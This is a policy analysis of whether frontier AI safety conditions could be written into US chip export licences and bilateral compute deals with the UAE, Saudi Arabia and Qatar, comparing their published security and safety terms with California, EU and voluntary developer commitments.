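# Can Frontier AI Safety Commitments Be Built Through Bilateral Compute Deals?

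## What is a compute deal, and what would a safety condition in one say?

A compute deal is an agreement that gives a country or a company access to large amounts of advanced chips or data-centre capacity. "Compute" means processing power, and the chips are specialised ones that train and run frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The United States controls the export of most of these chips. Since 2025 it has used that control to make separate deals with individual countries, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia among the first. These deals mainly cover who may obtain the chips, but they could in principle also cover how developers test, secure and release what they build with them. A worldwide treaty on those practices would take years to negotiate, if enough states wanted one at all, so attaching safety rules to deals that governments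 are already making is an appealing option.

### Why chips give a government leverage

Training a frontier model means adjusting many billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a very large dataset. One chip would take far too long, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips or more, linked by fast networks. The research group Epoch AI measures the size of these data centres in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. By its count, the largest AI data centre had 100,000 units in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI projects that, if current trends continue, the largest single training run could use around 2.5 million units by about the end of 2027.

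*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the standard argument for governing AI through this hardware. A chip serves a limited number of users at once and its holder can exclude others, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance, and big data centres are hard to hide. Supply also depends on very few firms: Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Rivals have not reduced this concentration much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese contender, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

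The power to exclude users from a chip belongs to whoever possesses it, which after delivery is an operator in another country. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which models are running in it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that learning this would require the owners to monitor and report on their customers' workloads, which raises privacy problems. For safety conditions, control over chips is therefore a good way to count chips and refuse access to them, but a much poorer way to judge what a model can do. This control may also weaken over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to better algorithms, which reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs, and to countries that may one day make their own chips.

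### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Its authority covers chips made in Taiwan because US law applies to foreign-made products derived from American technology.

A safety condition can be written into an export licence only if the sale requires one, and not every sale does. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules after BIS changed the list of destinations in November 2026. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to countries in three of BIS's risk groups, one of which consists of states under a US arms embargo and includes China. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company and the exporter reports the shipment. Sales to companies headquartered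 in China or another embargoed state require a licence wherever the company operates. Sales to ordinary buyers in Japan or Britain do not.

BIS's *Part 750* sets out the licensing procedure for exports. The exporter applies, naming the goods, their end use and the parties. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and a department that receives one has 30 days to recommend denial or approval, "with or without conditions or riders". Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process has a 90-day limit, which can be paused while officials check the recipient's reliability or while the State Department obtains assurances from the recipient's government about how the goods will be used. A host state, the state where the data centre stands, can already use such assurances to support a particular shipment.

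The exporter holds the licence and is responsible for meeting its conditions, except those that BIS assigns to another party in the transaction. The exporter must give that party those conditions in writing. A licence usually lasts four years, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice.

When goods become eligible for export without a licence, the conditions in earlier licences stop binding both the exporter and the foreign buyer. BIS made such a change in July 2026 when it published *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) in the Federal Register, which lets UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. On a plain reading, any condition in an earlier licence for those buyers lapsed that day unless their entry on the list restates it, though general bars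 on certain end uses and users remain. A licence is the most natural place for a safety condition, but a partner that earns trust on security may no longer be bound by one. Anyone who wants safety conditions to last would therefore have to put them somewhere else as well.

### Three kinds of agreement

A compute deal could be an agreement between governments, such as the framework on AI cooperation that the United States and the UAE concluded in May 2025. Chips can't be shipped on the basis of such a framework alone. BIS had to give it legal effect, which it did through the July 2026 list.

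Entry on the list and a licence with conditions are both bargains between a government and a company. Under its UAE rule, BIS decides on each applicant case by case, considering its ability to comply and its track record. The terms can be very specific, such as the requirement that two UAE-based AI companies on the list become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The terms also don't have to concern security. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites President Trump's announcement in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would get licences to sell certain chips to China on condition that they paid the government 15% of the revenue.

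Companies also make deals with each other that governments approve without being a party to them. Microsoft invested in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in 2024. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the US government was not formally a party to the deal, but senior officials publicly endorsed it. The Council on Foreign Relations column *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) says the US government also forced G42 to give up its Chinese hardware before it could receive Microsoft's investment.

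Large projects tend to involve all three, and a safety condition could go into any of them. A state can promise to pass a law or admit inspectors, but it does not have the model to test. A company that promises tests in a commercial contract owes them to another company, which may value the rent more than the test results and can usually waive the duty without telling anyone.

### Security conditions and safety conditions

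A security condition is a term meant to keep chips, computing power or model weights away from barred users. A safety condition governs how a developer tests, safeguards, deploys or reports on a model, whoever the user is. An American laboratory that rents computing capacity in Abu Dhabi could meet every security condition and still release a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen.

Existing US rules offer many templates for security conditions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the BIS rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, requires the exporter to certify that the buyer will run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", which means identifying customers and screening them before giving them access. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security and list remote users with links to any of eight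 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule provides for a third-party laboratory to test the chips and confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter has stated, but it does not require anyone to test an AI model.

An invented security clause along these lines might read:

> The Operator shall establish the identity of each Tenant and its ultimate parent company before giving the Tenant access to the Covered Chips. The Operator shall refuse access to every Barred Person and send the Licensing Authority a current list of Tenants every three months.

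An invented safety clause would need more machinery:

> (a) Before deploying a Covered Model that it trained or runs on the Covered Chips, the Developer shall test the model for the dangerous capabilities in Annex A and send the results to the Safety Authority. (b) The Developer and the Operator shall protect the model's weights to the standard in Annex B. (c) Each of them shall report a serious incident to the Safety Authority within 72 hours of learning of it. (d) If the model crosses a risk threshold in Annex C, the Developer shall halt training and deployment until the Safety Authority confirms that the safeguards are adequate.

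The operator runs the data centre, and the tenant rents computing power in it. The tenant is often the developer and may be a rival of the operator. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. The invented clauses divide duties unevenly among these parties.

| Duty | Who must perform it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screen tenants (security) | Operator | Tenants, who must disclose their owners; host state, which must allow checks |
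| Test before deployment (safety) | Developer, usually as tenant | An authority able to judge the results |
| Protect weights (safety, sometimes security) | Developer and operator | Host state, which must not seize or copy them |
| Report incidents (safety) | Developer; operator for breaches of the site | Host state, if its secrecy laws stand in the way |
| Halt at a threshold (safety) | Developer | Operator, which could cut off access if the developer refused |

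A duty to protect model weights is a security condition if it requires keeping them from Chinese companies, and a safety condition if it requires guarding a dangerous model against any thief, to a standard that rises with the model's capabilities. The locks and software may be the same in both cases. The November 2026 rule also removed the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes, so either duty would now have to be a condition on the chips or rest on some other law.

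Most of the safety duties fall on the developer, which may be neither the exporter nor the buyer of the chips. The licence therefore has to impose those duties on the operator, and the operator has to include them in the rental contract. They can be lost at either step. US law has begun to regulate the use of chips after they are sold. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires a data centre to get a licence if it later starts supplying significant volumes of compute to companies headquartered in China, even if no such customer was expected when the chips arrived. But this requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on how it tests its models.

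### What would count as a coherent regime

The question is whether safety conditions in separately negotiated compute deals could form a coherent regime or would leave a patchwork in which developers and host states look for the least demanding terms. A regime counts as coherent here if it passes four tests.

*Similar terms* means that a developer that moves a model from one host state to another should face materially the same duties, even if the wording differs. *Wide coverage* means that the conditions should apply to most of the compute on which developers train and run frontier models. This is hard to achieve through deals with foreign hosts, because Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Conditions attached to companies rather than locations would cover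 more compute, since five American firms owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

*Credible enforcement* means that somebody can detect a breach and would be willing to impose a painful penalty, even on a valued customer or ally. *Consistent interpretation* means that authorities apply the same terms in the same way after the deals are signed. Two deals may both require a report of any "serious incident", but the shared wording achieves very little if one authority counts a near miss and the other requires casualties.

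The first argument for building such a regime deal by deal is speed, since two governments can settle terms without waiting for a hundred others to agree. BIS put the UAE rule on public display on 10 July 2026, and it took effect the same day because the governing statute exempts such rules from prior notice and comment. The supplier also has more leverage than most treaty negotiators, because the other side badly wants the compute. CSET argued in 2025 that the Gulf partnerships could become prototypes if Washington built governance and technical safeguards into the infrastructure, but warned that progress in Chinese chipmaking might soon end the opportunity. Later evidence on Chinese chipmaking is more favorable to Washington. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

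However, leverage produces similar terms only if the supplier wants the same thing every time and the buyers have similar things to trade. The Gulf states brought what CFR describe as abundant capital, energy and accommodating regulations. Few other hosts can match that, and one that can is well placed to bargain a safety condition away. The supplier can also use its leverage for other ends, as it did with the 15% revenue share. Secrecy makes differences between deals harder to see or correct. When the Gulf deals were announced, Just Security could not establish what security conditions would attach to the chips, who would have remote access or what penalties would follow a violation. A third country cannot copy or object to a clause it has never read. Either side can also back out. Washington can withhold licences, and a host can freeze its payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or, in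 the extreme case that Just Security raise, try to seize the chips. The host's position improves with every shipment that arrives.

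## What do the deals signed so far require?

Of the Gulf deals, the oldest, a 2024 agreement between two companies, has the closest thing to a public safety condition. The government deals that followed are much larger, but nearly everything officials have released about them concerns security and investment. Most of this material is press releases. Only the UAE rule of July 2026 is public in full, so unpublished licences or contracts may contain safety conditions that the press releases don't mention.

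### Microsoft and G42, 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. According to Microsoft (2024), an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the partnership's work on security, compliance and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which draws on Reuters interviews, the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

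Microsoft has not released the text of its agreement with G42, but its executives described parts of it to Reuters. G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on the UAE courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries. No other Gulf deal has a published penalty this specific. The weakness is that Microsoft decides whether to impose the penalties, and it owns part of G42, which is also a large customer of its cloud business. Nothing the executives described would let either government insist on a penalty.

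Microsoft (2025) later listed the agreement's subjects, which include site and network security, export control compliance, data protection, responsible AI and customer screening. Both companies must "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in these areas. American cybersecurity standards are detailed enough for an auditor to check compliance. The US standard for responsible AI is much harder to identify, and Microsoft did not name one.

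Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) reports that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies, partly because of "the commitments made to the U.S. and UAE governments". The policies include safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, as well as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A compliance committee from the two companies meets every quarter.

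This is a real safety term, similar to the testing duty in the invented safety clause above. However, the announcement does not name any dangerous capabilities to test for or any outside authority that would see the results. Microsoft also wrote the policies, so unless the unpublished text prevents it, Microsoft could loosen them for both companies at once.

Without the agreement's text, it is also impossible to tell which models the term covers. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), CSET's study of the Gulf deals, concludes that the agreement appears to apply only to the cloud systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. On that reading, it would not cover G42's training of Jais, an Arabic-English language model, in the United States with the chipmaker Cerebras. But Microsoft's announcement describes a commitment to the safe development of "the two companies' generative AI models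 and applications", with no such limit.

The chips needed export licences. Axios' *Scoop* (2024), citing sources familiar with the deal, reported the conditions of one licence, which BIS approved in September 2024 for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. This covered people physically in China and anyone working for an organisation headquartered there. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries. This prohibition regulates training, as a safety condition might, but it depends entirely on who the customer is. Under the reported terms, an approved customer could train any model.

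Microsoft says its licences from the Biden administration let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. Licences that the Trump administration approved in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. The new shipments consisted of GB300s, which are much more powerful than A100s, so the number of physical chips was far smaller than 60,400. Microsoft called the safeguards on these licences "updated and stringent" but did not describe them.

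### The US-UAE framework, May 2025

The two governments made a direct agreement a year after the companies did. The U.S. Department of Commerce published a four-paragraph version as the *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The United States promises to facilitate closer cooperation, including a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The project has to meet "robust US security standards", which the statement does not specify. The governments also agreed to ease UAE investment in the United States and to set up a joint working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The only wording that could support a safety condition refers to "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", which covers infrastructure rather than models.

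The security terms are slightly clearer in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE agreed to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of controlled chips, or access to them, to anyone not allowed to have them. The two governments would strengthen know-your-customer checks and reserve the campus's compute for large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes the White House on further UAE commitments. The UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The investment promise is the easiest of all these to measure.

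Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department said how many chips the deal would cover, but Reuters' sources spoke of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports a preliminary split of 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies operating data centres in the UAE. Chavez expected the licences to bar Chinese technology and personnel and to require usage logs, audits and US inspection rights. These terms would be considerably stronger than those in the public statements, but neither government has published them. The first licences under the framework went to American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025).

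G42 is funding and building the first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, and Chavez expected OpenAI and other American companies to supply and operate the models and software. With around 100,000 GB300 chips, it would be large enough for frontier work. Yet Chavez found that it had no equivalent of the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, and the detailed security conditions were still unresolved in October 2025. His account, which relies on public sources, includes no safety obligation from OpenAI to the UAE or the US government. OpenAI presumably applies its own safety policies to the models it runs in Abu Dhabi, but it can change them without asking the UAE. Its contracts with G42 and any understandings with the UAE government may include safety terms that aren't public.

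### Saudi Arabia and the approvals of November 2025

The Saudi agreements are even less specific. On 18 November 2025 the White House announced a memorandum of understanding on AI. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, quotes the official fact sheet as promising Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* reported that the White House had no further details at the time. The next day the two countries' foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that includes the supply of advanced semiconductors. Their joint statement, carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*, refers to "shared security commitments" and mutual economic benefit.

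The Commerce Department approved actual exports on 19 November. Under its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The House Republican Policy Committee puts the total at 70,000. Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors compliance. The statement adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still working out the details when they announced the approvals.

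Nobody outside the negotiations can be sure what the "reporting requirements" cover. They could include reports on dangerous models or serious incidents, but they probably concern where the chips are and who uses them, since the rest of the statement is about security and American technological leadership.

The approved amounts were small compared with the plans. Mohammed Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute, estimated that one gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips. He considered the approvals important mainly because they established the legal mechanism for much larger sales.

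That mechanism could apply to very different projects. Chavez compared two that Humain had announced earlier in 2025. In the first, Amazon would run the cloud systems, and Humain would build and run Saudi language models on them. In the second, Humain would own and operate "AI factories" full of Nvidia chips, which Saudi officials intended to use for training national models. He found no public company-level security agreement for either project. A safety condition would be much easier to attach to the first project, because an American company would stay in control of the systems, whereas in the second a state-owned company would be both operator and developer.

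### The UAE rule of July 2026

Deliveries to the Gulf were slow. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the ambassador confirmed a first batch of Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the framework. In July BIS stopped requiring licences for the most important buyers and moved the UAE into a country group that includes traditional US allies in Europe and Asia. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, had this status.

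Membership of the group does not by itself entitle a UAE company to advanced chips. As the rule's text in the Federal Register explains, BIS still enforces the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved recipients. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
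- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, together with their subsidiaries.

A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company the result and, if approved, to start adding it to the list. The Departments of Defense and Energy can recommend denying an ordinary licence but have no stated role in this decision.

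The rule states the case-by-case criteria mentioned earlier, which fall under US national security and foreign policy interests, for a related licence exception. That exception covers certain military and dual-use goods and relies on the same list. For chips, the rule sets out the same procedure but no separate criteria. The wording is broad enough that BIS could probably consider a company's record on model safety, but it is not required to.

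The rule does not require companies to test models, adopt safeguards or report incidents involving AI models. The absence of these requirements from the rule is stronger evidence than their absence from a press release, because the rule's text is the law. A side agreement with a particular company could still contain a safety condition. The rule lets the Secretary decide the "scope" of each approval, but this refers to which goods the company may receive, not what it may do with them.

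There is no limit on quantity either. BIS said it intends to review licence applications favourably for one buyer outside the list, the Abu Dhabi AI investment company MGX.

Anthropic's models can be offered in the UAE even though Anthropic is not on the list of American companies. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers, as well as its own. Approval therefore depends on the company that receives the chips, even when they run another company's models.

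The law firm Morgan Lewis advised clients in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) to expect the rule to be the template for other Gulf or strategic partners, but the next Gulf deal followed a different pattern.

### The Qatar deal of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it had agreed with the government of Qatar to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The announcement is titled *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

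The deal imposes "rigorous security requirements", including rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on know-your-customer checks. BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not give the details of these rules or list any safety conditions.

Unlike the UAE rule, the Qatar deal has a cap and an end date. It also gives the national company a third of the chips, compared with the fifth that G42 was reportedly to receive under the preliminary UAE plan. The Qatar announcement refers only to "advanced chips", whereas the November 2025 approvals counted chips in GB300-equivalents. If the unpublished terms have no conversion rule, Qatar could get far more computing power under the same cap by waiting for newer models.

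The wording also leaves room to add safety conditions later. The department "has agreed to authorize" exports, so BIS presumably still has licences to issue, and it could include the conditions in them. Qatar might object that this changes the deal, especially if the agreement already lists all the conditions, which is not publicly known.

### The terms side by side

In the table, "unpublished" means the parties announced the deal without giving the term. "None" means the full text is public and has no such term. General US export law applies to all exports in the table.

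| Term | Microsoft–G42 (2024) | US–UAE framework (2025) | G42 and Humain approvals (2025) | UAE rule (2026) | Qatar deal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 21,500, then 60,400 more A100-equivalents | Unpublished; reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each | No cap | Up to 300,000 chips |
| Recipients | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | US cloud companies and approved providers; reportedly 20% of chips for G42 | G42; Humain | UAE agencies; G42 and Core42; eight US companies | QAI (100,000); US-operated centres (200,000) |
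| Published security terms | Know-your-customer; no model training by Chinese firms; reported limits on personnel | Anti-diversion; know-your-customer; closer security regulations | "Rigorous" requirements, content unpublished | Approved recipients only; general end-use and end-user controls | Physical and remote access; know-your-customer; details unpublished |
| Published safety terms | Responsible AI policies, including red teaming | Unpublished, if any | Unpublished, if any | None | Unpublished, if any |
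| Monitor | Joint company committee; BIS for licences | Joint government working group | BIS | BIS | BIS |
| Duration | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Open-ended; to 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | Through 2028 |
| Penalty | Financial penalties; London arbitration | Unpublished | Unpublished | None specific to the list | Unpublished |

The security terms are worded fairly similarly across deals, especially on know-your-customer checks, which is some evidence that one supplier can get similar terms in separate negotiations. It is impossible to tell how far the similarity extends, because two deals can both require "rigorous" checks but differ on how often an operator must repeat them or which customers it must refuse.

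### The technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

Three other US agreements from 2025 give a role to national institutes that work on AI safety or security, but they don't supply chips in return. The United States and Britain signed one of them on 18 September 2025. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is to work with the UK AI Security Institute on best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, and on standards for AI models. The institutes also intend to exchange staff and to better understand what the most advanced models can do. A safety condition would need this kind of expertise, since someone would have to decide whether a developer's test results are acceptable.

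The memorandum encourages exports of chips, data centres and models from both countries, but no clause ties those exports to the institutes' work or findings. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can leave with 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date. It takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate economic deal.

The Japanese agreement followed in October. It will "refocus" the partnership between the American centre and the Japan AI Safety Institute on metrology and standards, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The White House's announcement of the British deal, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), also uses "refocus". The word suggests a move from a broader safety agenda towards technical measurement, although the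 British text still includes the study of advanced capabilities.

The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service (AIP, 2025) described the Japanese and South Korean deals as very similar to the British one, so South Korea's institute will probably have a comparable role. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, considered the joint promotion of AI exports fundamental to both Asian deals, which suggests that they don't make chips harder to get.

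The United States would also have little to withhold, at least from Britain and Japan, where ordinary buyers need no licence for advanced chips. Both countries have institutes that could help judge a frontier model. Washington has more leverage over Gulf buyers, who do need its permission or approval, but the published terms of their deals give no such institute a role. The nearest Gulf equivalent in Microsoft's account is the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi, which promotes standards and research. Its founders are Microsoft, G42 and a UAE university, so it would hardly be an independent judge of either company.

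### Are the Gulf terms strict enough?

Critics in Congress objected to the secrecy of the first deal before any chips had shipped under it. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, told Reuters in 2024 that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and that he feared Chinese espionage. Axios reported that a House committee had also found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 gave up its Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, but a fund overseen by its chairman reportedly took over those investments.

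The July 2026 rule drew sharper criticism. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments. Limits on remote access from China were part of the earlier licences, so they ended when the licence requirement did. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The article also questions the administration's motives, noting that the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

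The November 2026 rule on remote access by Chinese companies probably makes part of this criticism out of date. Its licence requirement seems likely to apply to the UAE's approved recipients as it does to other operators, which would restore one of the most important limits in the old licences. It would not restore any other terms of those licences, such as the reported restrictions on personnel.

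Defenders of the rule point to the controls that remain. Morgan Lewis says the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced chips to the UAE, because companies outside the list still need a licence. Approved companies are still subject to bans on certain end uses and users, and anyone who knowingly deals in diverted chips breaks the law. BIS cites the UAE's own trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there.

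The UAE goes further and calls the partnership a "gold standard". Its embassy's main evidence is a system that G42 is piloting. The system is meant to track the workloads on G42's chips cryptographically and show American partners in real time that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, welcomed the system and called it "a voluntary framework". If it works, it could give officials better information than an ordinary licence does. But because it is voluntary, G42 could abandon it without breaching the rule.

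Strict terms also have drawbacks. Chavez wants clearer and more uniform conditions, but warns that slow American decisions could send customers to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Soliman supports the November 2025 approvals, but asks the Commerce Department to publish its requirements so that companies know their obligations before they invest. This is a good reason to publish them even if the existing terms are as rigorous as officials claim.

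The critics have the better case on the UAE rule, because its defenders can't identify a published condition that replaces the ones in the old licences. The defenders can cite general export law and G42's good conduct. Public evidence can't settle the dispute over Qatar and Humain, because neither side can show what the security requirements are.

This argument hardly addresses how developers test and safeguard their models. Chavez comes closest, warning that national AI programmes in the Gulf could adopt their own practices on transparency and dangerous uses, while the US would see little of how they train models. Lawfare also lists misuse of advanced models as a risk and calls for "clear conditions" on Gulf recipients, but the specific conditions it proposes concern investment and ties to Chinese technology.

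## Which developers could these conditions reach?

The lack of published safety terms in the Gulf deals matters less to the extent that other rules already bind the same developers wherever they work, and to some extent they do. California and the European Union have put legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and in the autumn of 2026 several large developers signed one or both of two voluntary pledges. None of these laws or pledges depends on where the chips are. A safety condition in a compute deal is therefore worth having only if it reaches developers that the laws and pledges miss, or requires something they leave out.

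### The rules that follow the developer

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems are fixed.

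In December the White House announced dates for these steps. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

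Mascellino mentions no exception for foreign sites, so a signatory that trains a model in Abu Dhabi should presumably apply the same controls there. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that ignored it would break no law. The accord also has few members. Of the eight American companies that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, while Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle did not.

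The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, is more international. On the first day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Bahrain is the only Gulf state on the later list, which includes no developers based in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or China.

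Developers who signed the declaration promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", even during training. A developer that rents space in a data centre can stop its own work there, but the data centre's owner has made no such promise. Signatories must also comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, which adds little in a host state that has no such authority. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

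The two laws do have penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Act's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where training happens, so an American company can't escape it by moving a training run to the Gulf. Enforcing it against a foreign company with no business in California would be much harder. The Act may not last, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

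The EU's AI Act reaches further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. However, a developer that trains a model in the Gulf and offers it only outside Europe has none of these duties. The Act also exempts AI systems that are used only for military purposes, and the UAE's armed forces are among the buyers that no longer need a licence for advanced chips.

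### Four groups of developers

American companies that train at home do most of the world's frontier training, and a condition on exported chips can't reach them directly because their chips never leave the country. Washington could reach some of them indirectly by making a company's place on the UAE list depend on how it tests its models everywhere, including in the United States. That might influence OpenAI or Google, but a developer content to stay in the United States could ignore it.

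For American companies that use foreign data centres, a safety condition would largely duplicate duties they already have. OpenAI, which is due to use the Stargate UAE campus, has signed both pledges and is subject to both laws. A licence condition could still give the voluntary pledges legal force. For example, it could require OpenAI's outside auditor to inspect the Abu Dhabi site and send the findings to BIS as well as to OpenAI's board. It could also bind G42, the local partner building the campus, which has signed neither pledge but whose staff may be able to steal model weights or cut off the power.

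Developers based in the host states have the fewest existing duties. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, makes the Falcon models, and Humain develops the ALLaM family of Arabic-language models. Neither has signed either pledge. Their models have also been fairly small. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below both legal thresholds.

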